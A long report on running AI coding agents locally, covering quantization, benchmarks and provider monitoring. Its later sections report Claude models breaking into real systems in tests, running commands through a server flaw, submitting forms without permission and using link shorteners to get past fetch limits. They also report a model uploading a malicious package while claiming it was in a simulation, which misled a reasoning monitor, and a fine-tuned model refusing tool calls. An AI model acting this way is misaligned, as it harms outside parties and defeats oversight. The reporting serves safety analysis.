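Kim first records the BF16 model at work as an agent on open-source software, leaving out every project that also appears in DeepSWE. These recordings contain long stretches that the model only reads. If an agent opens a file of 2,000 tokens and then writes a 30-token call to edit it, an ordinary average over all tokens gives nearly 99% of the weight to the file. NariQ's loss counts only the tokens that the model wrote:

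loss = average over model-written tokens of KL(BF16 ‖ quantized)

The quantized model still receives the file as input, but its predictions of the file's contents aren't counted, because an agent never has to produce those contents.

The next step decides how many bits each module (here, one weight matrix) should get. For a small rounding error E, the loss it causes is roughly

ℓ = ½ · E · H · E

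where H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. H is far too large to compute for a whole matrix. But the gradient of the loss, which standard training software can calculate, is approximately H · E, and from it Kim can estimate ℓ for each module at its current number of bits. The method behind the GSQ-RCO files also uses the gradient, but Kim argues that its score is nearly the same for every possible new width, so it misses how much damage a module would suffer at two bits compared with five.

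To predict the loss at other widths, NariQ assumes that it follows the average squared error of the trellis code, which falls about fourfold with each added bit. Suppose two modules of equal size have estimated losses of 1 and 10 at three bits, and the budget allows three bits on average:

| Bits for the first module | Bits for the second | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
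| 2 | 4 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 + 0.6 = 16.6 |

Moving one bit to the sensitive module helps, while moving two does harm. NariQ solves the same problem for all modules at once, but its estimates were wrong at one bit. Raising twelve modules from one bit to two lowered the KL divergence by 7.2%, far more than predicted, and added only 0.021 bits per weight overall. Kim therefore keeps every such layer at two bits or more.

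The output layer gets separate treatment. It has one row of weights per vocabulary entry, but only about 13% of the entries appear in the model's output from the calibration sessions. An error in a token's logit affects the KL divergence roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.21 for a token with a probability of 30% and 0.0001 for one with a probability of 0.01%, so the same error affects the divergence about 2,000 times as much when it falls on the likelier token.

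NariQ sorts the rows into 16 bands by average probability and chooses the number of bits for each band separately. At three bits per weight, this lowered the KL divergence by 12.1%. Rare tokens keep at least two bits, because one bit made predictions worse on texts that use them, such as those in other languages.

Finally, NariQ adjusts the scales while the integers stay fixed. It uses 70% agent sessions and 30% general material, including mathematics, science and chat. Kim first tried agent sessions alone, which produced a 2-bit file that scored 77.3% on AIME. Adding the general material raised the score to 86.0%. A model's agent and mathematical abilities can evidently decline separately.

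### How well the NariQ files work

Kim tested the files with Claude Code and a context of 262,144 tokens. Each DeepSWE task got one attempt with a three-hour limit, and each of 82 Terminal-Bench tasks got three attempts. The differences from BF16 are in percentage points, with one standard error.

| Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | New DeepSWE tests passed | Difference | Terminal-Bench score | Difference | AIME |
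|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (BF16) | 44 | 83.0% | | 62.6 | | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 47 | 84.9% | +1.9 ± 3.2 | 63.8 | +1.2 ± 3.5 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 46 | 84.5% | +1.5 ± 3.6 | 60.2 | −2.4 ± 3.2 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 33 | 75.7% | −7.3 ± 3.3 | 52.4 | −10.2 ± 3.5 | 86.0% |

The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit files score within the margin of error of BF16, but the 2.0-bit file is clearly worse. Its test pass rate is only 7 points lower, but it solves a quarter fewer tasks because DeepSWE's all-or-nothing rule magnifies the decline.

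Given the standard errors, the share of tests passed by the 3.0-bit file could be up to 4 points below BF16's at the 95% level. The number of solved tasks is even less certain, because with one attempt per task, two equally good agents could easily differ by seven tasks. The result of 47 against 44 therefore doesn't rule out the loss of a tenth that is disputed at four bits.

NariQ's apparent lead over other small files is much larger than that. At three bits it solves 107% as many DeepSWE tasks as BF16, while the GSQ-RCO file of the same size solves 63% as many. But the two percentages come from different harnesses, because Kim took the second from Unsloth, which uses mini-swe-agent. Dividing each score by BF16's score in the same harness only partly corrects for this. A direct test would run the GSQ-RCO file in Kim's setup, and Kim hasn't reported one.

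Kim used the same program to calculate the KL divergence of every file, on tokens the model wrote in agent sessions that were not part of the calibration. Comparing these figures with the DeepSWE results gives an indirect check.

| File | Bits per weight | KL divergence in agent sessions | DeepSWE tasks, share of BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NariQ | 3.00 | 0.006 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 0.012 | 105% |
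| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 0.028 | 72% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 0.028 | 63% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 0.028 | 75% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ2_S | 2.75 | 0.044 | 61% |
| UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | 0.045 | 54% |
| EXL3 "2.20" | 2.91 | 0.048 | 24% |
| UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 0.059 | 32% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ2_XS | 2.50 | 0.062 | 42% |

Three files have a KL divergence of 0.028. NariQ's 2-bit file keeps 75% of the tasks that BF16 solved, and the other two keep 72% and 63%. If Kim's harness made quantized files look better, NariQ's file should have been well ahead of both. The advantage of the larger NariQ files is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. Schwartz found that KL divergence did not predict how well a small coding agent worked. The relation is loose here too, since two files near 0.045 keep 54% and 24%, but the measure is more useful than in Schwartz's test, perhaps because it counts only the tokens that an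 agent writes.

It is less clear which part of NariQ accounts for its good results. EXL3 also uses trellis codes but does badly for its size, so trellis codes alone aren't enough. Yet in Kim's record of the development, switching to trellis codes reduced the divergence by a factor of 3.2, and all the later changes together reduced it by a further factor of 2.7. Kim didn't run the agent benchmarks after each step.

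All these results come from one model and one harness, and Kim works for Nari Labs, which publishes the files. Kim ran the benchmarks through SGLang, a server runtime, but local users need Nari Labs' modified version of llama.cpp, which is tuned for one generation of NVIDIA cards.

The 3.0-bit file takes 10.1 GB, but a full context of 262,144 tokens adds 17.2 GB of uncompressed KV cache, so the setup Kim tested needs a 32 GB card. At DeepSWE's median context of 92,000 tokens, the cache takes 6 GB. The total of 16.1 GB would leave about 1 GB free on a 16 GB card, and the agent would run out of memory on longer tasks. Compressing the cache as well would help, but Kim hasn't yet tested NariQ that way.

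## Model size and the distance to the frontier

A 16 GB card can hold either Qwen3.8-27B at three bits per weight or a 9-billion-parameter model at eight bits, since each file takes about 10 GB. The larger model starts with more ability but loses more precision to quantization, so only tests can show which makes the better agent.

Models with files of equal size generate text at about the same rate, but the 9B model reads its input about three times as fast because it has a third of the larger model's parameters. Input speed matters more to an agent than generation speed.

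### Equal memory, different sizes

Prejzner's benchmark of Polish models gives the closest comparison, because Bielik-Minitron-7B is derived from Bielik-11B. His scores can be paired by similar file size, although he did not match the models by memory. The sizes below are estimated from the nominal parameter counts and llama.cpp's usual bits per weight.

| Approximate file size | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B |
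|---|---|---|
| 7 GB | 53.7% (Q4_K_M) | 44.8% (Q8_0) |
| 5.6 GB | 71.6% (Q3_K_M) | 46.3% (Q6_K) |
| 4.3 GB | 4.5% (Q2_K) | 50.7% (Q4_K_M) |

For this pair, the larger model is the better choice until its file drops below the point where k-quants collapse.

Larger models at four bits also beat smaller ones at 16 bits in other tests, though less clearly. In the programming contests of Mehboob and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B succeeded in 9% to 10% of attempts at four bits, while the 7B version succeeded in 7.8% at 16 bits and used twice the memory. A gap that small could be due to chance. In the telecom test by Jang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.3% at four bits and Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.6% at 16 bits, using roughly equal memory. But the 9B model scored 95.2% at four bits, so the test is probably too easy to show a difference between the two models.

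Docker's *Which local model should I use for tool calling?* compares 21 models as shopping assistants that search for products and fill a cart. It reports an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's calls that were valid (P) with the share of the required calls that it made (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Qwen3-14B scored 0.971 at 4 bits, in a file of about 9 GB, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.933 at 16 bits, which takes 16 GB. But the 14B model scored 0.943 at 6 bits, so differences of 0.03 may not be meaningful. Size alone didn't decide the ranking, since a 4-bit Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.607 and a Gemma 3 with 4 billion scored 0.733.

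For long tasks, there is no comparison between a larger model at low precision and a smaller one at higher precision. Unsloth and Kim measured how Qwen3.8-27B's performance on DeepSWE changes as its files get smaller, but they ran no such smaller model. Someone choosing between a 2-bit 27B file and an 8-bit 9B file for this work has to test both.

### Newer models of the same size

A model's release date can matter more than its size or precision. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same number of parameters and came out less than four months apart, but Qwen reports that the older model solves 13.3% of DeepSWE tasks and the newer one 42.2%. The smallest version of Qwen3.8-27B in Unsloth's DeepSWE tests, a file under 8 GB with 2.27 bits per weight, solved 12.8%, nearly matching the older model at 16 bits. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different harnesses.

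*Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* lists models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the sizes of their quantized files. Among models with files of 17 to 22 GB, scores range from 34.2% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 59.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, has a 63 GB file and scores 18.7%. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, scores 50.8%.

Much larger models aren't always clearly ahead on harder work either. Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection announced in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it solves 43.3% of DeepSWE tasks, about one point more than Qwen3.8-27B. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is larger, 80.1% to 73.0%. Each developer ran its own tests, so small gaps mean little.

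Parameter counts can be misleading for small models. In *Can MCP Help a Small Local Model Shine?*, Jimenez Santamaria (2026) used the harness Goose on a 24 GB laptop to have two models check the health of a software project with tools she had built. Hermes 2 Pro Mistral 7B, which its makers had tuned for tool calls, described a procedure but didn't reliably run the tools. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, nominally a 4B model, fetched and correctly reported the project's basic data, release frequency, dependency age and security advisories.

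Hermes builds on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, so the trial also compares models from different generations. Jimenez Santamaria attributes the result to how well a model's call format fits the harness, and describes the trial as one experiment on one machine. She also notes that her tools did the difficult computing, while the model only had to call them and report the results.

### What fine-tuning adds

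Developers can also train a small model further on the work that an agent does. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for command-line tasks in *LiteCoder-Terminal*. They had a language model invent tasks and build a working environment, a solution and tests for each. Larger models from the company MiniMax attempted the tasks, and another model threw out recordings of attempts in which the agent looped, ignored error messages or gave up early. That left 11,255 recordings, averaging 27 turns each. The table gives the average score on three versions of Terminal-Bench before and after training on these recordings.

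| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.1% | 27.2% |

The trained 4B model performs about as well as the untrained 30B model. But training on the same recordings helped the 32B model even more, and its lead over the 4B model grew from 6 points to 14. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test harness, Terminus 2, which was also used in 87% of the recordings. The trained 32B model still solved only 18.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with the 59.3% listed for Qwen3.6-27B, so a model's original developer can achieve much more than this add-on training did.

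Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small models to be careful as well as competent. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a label for its effect. Pure tools only compute, read tools look at data, write tools make changes the user can correct later, and destructive tools do something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email.

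The labels let a program check an agent's conduct without a human or a second model to judge it. The program replays the agent's calls and checks that the user confirmed every destructive action, that the agent read data before changing it, and that it didn't repeat an action that would take effect again. Before training, Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in one test.

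Kovalenko and Redchych trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 53% | 99% |
| Unseen kinds of task, with distracting extra tools | 52% | 81% |
| An online shop with unseen tools | 74% | 83% |
| Multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley benchmark (BFCL) | 21.9% | 26.6% |

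The gain shrinks from 46 points to 5 as the tests become less like the training material. On the EffectWorld tests, the trained model also wrote about a third as many tokens, which helps on a slow laptop, partly because it learned to put several dependent calls into one turn. Three other models with 1.7 to about 4 billion parameters scored between 4% and 25% on familiar tasks before training and between 69% and 99% after.

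The model's caution transferred less well than its efficiency. It had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the tools in its training, and it asked much less often in the online shop, where placing an order spends money. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. An owner who gives such a model a new payment tool therefore can't count on it to ask before spending money.

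Training can also do harm that goes unnoticed. Kovalenko and Redchych added public collections of tool-use conversations to their training data. Some of these conversations contained stock refusals to make a call, and the model learned from them not to call tools. Its accuracy on BFCL's non-live questions, which were written for the benchmark rather than collected from users, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its scores in EffectWorld looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%, but a model trained without the refusals had trouble declining requests that no tool could handle. Adding examples in which an available tool almost fits the request fixed that, but made the model somewhat less likely to ask for confirmation.

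Results are similarly uneven for larger models. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes attempts to tune Qwen3.6 27B for particular harnesses. The tuning changed the model's behaviour, but whether it helped depended heavily on the training recordings and the format of their reasoning.

### The case for small specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues that developers should build most agents from small models. It defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

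"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that small models are enough for most of an agent's calls. Most calls are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into JSON or summarising a tool's output, and the harness accepts only a few forms of answer, so the model doesn't need broad knowledge. The paper estimates that a 7B model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and adds that a developer can fine-tune it overnight. It suggests logging an agent's calls, sorting them into recurring types and training a small model for each, while a large model handles the rest. It estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but it doesn't test this by replacing the models.

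EffectWorld supports the first part of this case, since a 4B model became almost perfect at a fixed set of office tasks. Its gains shrank on unfamiliar tools, which counts against relying on a specialist when the tools or tasks change. Two 8B models trained specifically for tool calls, xLAM and watt-tool, also had the lowest scores in Docker's ranking, 0.570 and 0.484. In an earlier trial they called tools even when the user wrote "Hi there!", although a mismatch with the software may have contributed.

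Belcak and colleagues discuss two objections to their own argument. The first is that large models may always understand language better in general, which helps even on narrow tasks. The second is that a busy data centre may run a large model more cheaply per request than a private machine runs a small one. They reply that fine-tuning and breaking tasks into simple steps reduce the first advantage, and they treat the second as an open economic question.

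Progress in general models further weakens the case for specialists. Building a specialist takes data and effort, whereas Alibaba tripled the DeepSWE score of its 27B model in four months without any work from users. A specialist could still be worthwhile for someone who processes the same kind of invoice every day. But a coding agent handles a different program each time, and much of its work is deciding what to do next, which no log of past calls fully covers.

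### One model, several scores

Qwen3.8-27B is the strongest candidate for a comparison with the frontier (the best models available anywhere), but its score depends on who tests it. The evaluation company Vals AI ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 on 72 models in the Terminus 2 harness and published its last results on 1 October 2026. The table compares its score for Qwen3.8-27B with other scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

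| Tester | Harness | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadixArk (4-bit weights) | Claude Code | 84 | 73.8% |
| Qwen | Terminus | 89 | 73.0% |
| Kim | Claude Code | 82 | 62.6% |
| Unsloth | mini-swe-agent | 82 | 59.2% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 89 | 58.4% |

The choice of tasks can't account for the spread in scores. If the model had solved all seven tasks that Kim left out, its score would have been (0.626 × 82 + 7) / 89, or 65.5%. The harness doesn't fully explain the spread either, since runs with Claude Code scored 73.8% and 62.6%, and runs with Terminus 73.0% and 58.4%.

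Time limits are a likely cause of at least the lowest score. Migdał reproduced Qwen's result with a limit of three hours per task. Vals AI used the benchmark's own limits, which are presumably shorter, and slow models did much worse in its tests than in others. In the next table, the published scores for the three Chinese models not made by Qwen come from Reflection. The other published scores come from Qwen, including its page for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the largest model in the series.

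| Model | Published score | Vals AI | Difference | Average time per task at Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 85.8% | 3.0 | 6.2 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.6% | 80.5% | 4.1 | 8.4 min |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.6% | 74.5% | 16.1 | 10.1 min |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 80.9% | 7.4 | 10.2 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2% | 71.5% | 16.7 | 13.1 min |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6% | 67.4% | 19.2 | 14.9 min |
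| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.0% | 58.4% | 14.6 | 14.9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6% | 71.9% | 12.7 | 15.5 min |

The two fastest models lost 3 to 4 points, while the four slowest lost 13 to 19. A user who can wait overnight may get results closer to the higher score. A user who needs an answer within 15 minutes may get less than the lower score if their laptop is much slower than a data centre.

Comparisons between models are only reliable within the same setup. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.6-27B, running in Claude Code, scored 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of the 79.6% Anthropic had published for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tuned harness alone can produce such a lead. Scores for closed models vary just as much. With OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and 57.3% at Vals AI.

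Microsoft's announcement of local coding with Foundry Local repeats Qwen's figures. Qwen measured the DeepSWE score with a 256K-token context. The 4-bit setup that Meswani describes for a 24 GB card is limited to 64K, less than the 92,000 tokens of a median DeepSWE run. The harness could shorten the conversation to fit, but the published score doesn't show how well that works.

### How far behind the frontier

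In Vals AI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 87.3%, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.4%. The local model failed more than three times as many tasks as either and used 1.12 million tokens per task, about four times as many as Opus 5.5. On DeepSWE, Qwen reports 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0% for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

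The gap is probably wider on harder tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, scores 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer set of 74 tasks, GLM-5.2 solves 5.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol solves 34.4%. The published chart includes no model small enough for consumer hardware, but there is little reason to expect a 27B model to do better than GLM-5.2.

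In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the distance in time by estimating how long models that run on a single consumer graphics card take to match the best models of any size. It assumed 4-bit weights, which limited the models to 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the best models within those limits and another to the best models overall, and calculated the average delay between the two lines.

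| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The estimate covers mostly question answering and assumes a context of only 8,000 tokens, which is too short for most agents. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The measure based on users' votes, which is harder to prepare for with practice questions, does show the longest lag.

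Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* contains no later estimate for consumer hardware, but it does have newer figures for open-weight models of any size. According to Epoch AI, these models trailed the frontier by four months on average in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Most of them are far too large for a graphics card.

Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August 2026, scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Qubrid, a company that sells access to models. A June calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the first closed model to reach 51 was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. The first to reach 52 can't have come earlier, so as a rough estimate, Qwen3.8-27B was at most a little over five months behind closed models on this index, if both scores use the same version of it.

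The delay appears somewhat longer on agent benchmarks. Qwen reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 73.0% for its model and 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. In Vals AI's results, the Qwen model also scores below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month. It is therefore at least six months behind on agent tasks, and perhaps much more, since neither Qwen nor Vals AI lists many older closed models.

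These figures measure the lag on release day, when it is shortest. By December, a user still running Qwen3.8-27B had an agent that performed worse than closed models released ten months earlier.

### What users report

Boykis and the software developer Alex Ellis both wrote about local coding agents in June 2026 and reached different conclusions. Boykis was delighted that Gemma 4 could handle an agent loop at all. Besides giving it small jobs such as refactoring, she asked it to build a recommendation system from an empty folder. The result was "pretty basic", but more than she would have thought possible a year before. She also often uses local models to look things up, and she calls none of the tasks groundbreaking.

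Ellis (2026), who runs a small company that sells infrastructure software, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that a graphics card for local models paid for itself within two or three months. But he can't trust Qwen unsupervised, because it falls into infinite loops and makes things up, and he still uses Claude or Codex for most of his work. He finds these faults worst in files quantized to fit a consumer card. His own card is an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation model, so most owners of consumer hardware would probably get worse results.

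The difference in their work explains much of the disagreement. Boykis gave her agent small jobs in Python that she could check at a glance. Ellis's company uses Go to write distributed systems, in which many processes run at once and a mistake may surface far from its cause. He notes that SWE-bench Verified consists of Python problems, and that most Python code does one thing at a time. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, which led some enthusiasts to say that local models were only 12% behind. Ellis found the gap much larger in his own work.

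Both accounts predate Qwen3.8-27B. Its gains on DeepSWE, which covers five languages, including Go, suggest it would do better on work like Ellis's. But it still fails more than half of the DeepSWE tasks, so the case for letting it work unsupervised is weaker.

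## What a provider can see, and what it cannot see of a local agent

When a user leaves a hosted agent unsupervised, the company that runs the model can check what the agent does. No AI company can do this for a local agent, although websites, employers and the user can each still see part of the agent's work.

### The parts of provider monitoring

Companies differ in how much of the following they do, but all of it depends on the model running on a server they control.

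| Part | With a hosted model | With a local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The company can ask for a phone number or a bank card and refuse some countries. | Anyone with the file and the hardware can run the model. |
| Logs | The company can store every prompt, output and tool call. | The only full record is on the user's machine, and the user can delete it. |
| Automatic screening | Software can check requests and outputs and block some of them. | The user decides whether to install any. |
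| Bans | The company can close an account. | There is no account to close. |
| Rate limits | The company can cap the number of requests. | Only the speed of the hardware limits use. |
| Correction or withdrawal | The company can replace a model or switch it off for everyone. | The old file works until its owner deletes it. |
| Incident reports | The company can warn victims and authorities. | The user or the victim has to notice and report. |

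Refusals that developers train into the weights are a separate safeguard, because they are part of the downloaded file.

The hardware limit on output is fairly high. Bartlett measured 44 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, or about 3.8 million tokens a day if the card runs continuously. The owner can also buy a second card without asking anyone's permission.

### Two propaganda campaigns that OpenAI banned

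On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed ChatGPT accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

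Location checks did little to stop them. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. The Iranian accounts did the same.

The content of the prompts was much more useful. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, so OpenAI could read the operators' own description of their work and check how much of it was true. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media had reached more people than fake social media accounts.

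If the operators had written those reports with a local model, OpenAI would have seen only what the public saw. Much of what the research centre published appeared to be original work by locally hired employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian operation, so someone looking for machine-written propaganda would have found mostly ordinary research.

Bans also have limits when a provider hosts the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban. In August 2026, OpenAI closed another group of Russian accounts, which were promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

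A single company may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different AI models at different stages. If one of those models is local, no company sees that stage, though the other stages may still provide clues. The campaign that came back after its ban asked ChatGPT for video prompts that seemed meant for other models, so OpenAI could at least tell that another model was involved.

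### Searching old records

Logs let a company find an incident long after it happened. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

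The search shows how much a company can examine once it has the records, and that an incident can go unnoticed in them for seven months. It doesn't show how closely Anthropic watches its customers, because these transcripts came largely from the company's own tests and training runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

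An owner who keeps complete logs of a local agent can search them too, but they cover only one machine. Suppose a thousand people run the same model locally, and it submits a form without permission once on each machine. If a company hosted the model instead, it could find a thousand similar cases and recognise a fault in the model. Each local user sees at most one case and may blame the prompt.

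Reporting is also harder, because the owner would have to work out whom the agent had affected and then admit it to them, perhaps at some legal risk. Anthropic had the same conflict of interest, but it has given METR, an outside evaluator, access to transcripts of the break-ins. Nobody can arrange this for local agents in general, because no one holds their transcripts.

### Screening calls before they run

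Automatic screening can stop a tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during testing. If a model tries aggressively to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught three of the break-ins. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim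 as true.

A local user can install similar protection by having the harness require approval for risky calls or a second model check them. But a 27B agent leaves little free memory on a 24 GB card, so the second model would have to be very small or run on another machine. Any alert would go to the user, which helps if the agent makes a mistake but not if the user is causing the harm.

### Withdrawing a model

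On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its newest models, Mythos and Fable, or to transfer them to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

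Anthropic disagreed with the government's handling of the matter but took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that the company cut off all customers, not only foreign ones, to ensure it complied. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

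Anthropic could do this because customers had access to the models but not the weights. If it had published the weights, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but existing copies would have kept working. Their owners could also have passed them on, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

A provider can also correct a problem for all its customers by moving them to a newer model and retiring the old one. In a simulated version of one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people download it. When Unsloth repaired a faulty 4-bit format in February 2026, anyone who didn't download the file again kept the faulty version.

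The permanence of downloaded weights is useful to lawful users, though. The June order cut off American customers it wasn't aimed at, while someone who owned a local copy would have kept working.

### Who can still see a local agent

Running the model locally hides the agent's prompts and reasoning, but its actions on other people's systems are as visible as before. In the earlier example of a local agent that pays a small firm's invoices, the bank sees each payment and can delay it or freeze the account, and the suppliers see the emails they receive. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, neither the bank nor the suppliers see the invoice or instruction that led it to do so.

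A website's operator can see the address that a request comes from, its timing and whatever the agent submits. The operator can block the address, demand a login or limit the number of requests, but often can't tell whether a person or a model sent them. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A police officer couldn't tell from those words that a language model wrote them. Anthropic could connect the tip to Claude because it was running the model.

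An employer can see much more on a computer it manages. Its software can list the programs running on a laptop, and its network logs can show that someone downloaded an 18 GB file from a model site. After that, an agent that works only on local files produces no outside traffic to log. But the employer can put a logging program between the harness and the runtime to record every prompt. None of this applies to an employee's private laptop.

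Model download sites can record which file went to which address and when, but not how the file was used afterward. Their records also miss some of the people who have a model, because people can copy files from one another and several uploaders often publish versions of the same model. Removing a model from a site affects only future downloads.

The user can see everything, including the full text of each prompt and call, if the harness saves it. But few people will read all 150 calls of a long coding task. A count of failed calls is quicker to check but can miss serious problems, such as the weather reports that Prejzner's 2-bit Bielik-11B invented.

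### PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program, PromptLock, used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, running under Ollama, to write its scripts as it ran, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI had released the model three weeks earlier.

ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack. ESET's samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that the program was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack.

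PromptLock is therefore evidence that such a program is possible, but not that criminals were using one. Its origin became known because the researchers contacted ESET themselves, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). If the program had used a hosted model, the provider could have looked for the account behind the requests. With a local model there was no such account, and criminals who had written the program would have had no reason to come forward.

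### Ollama servers open to the internet

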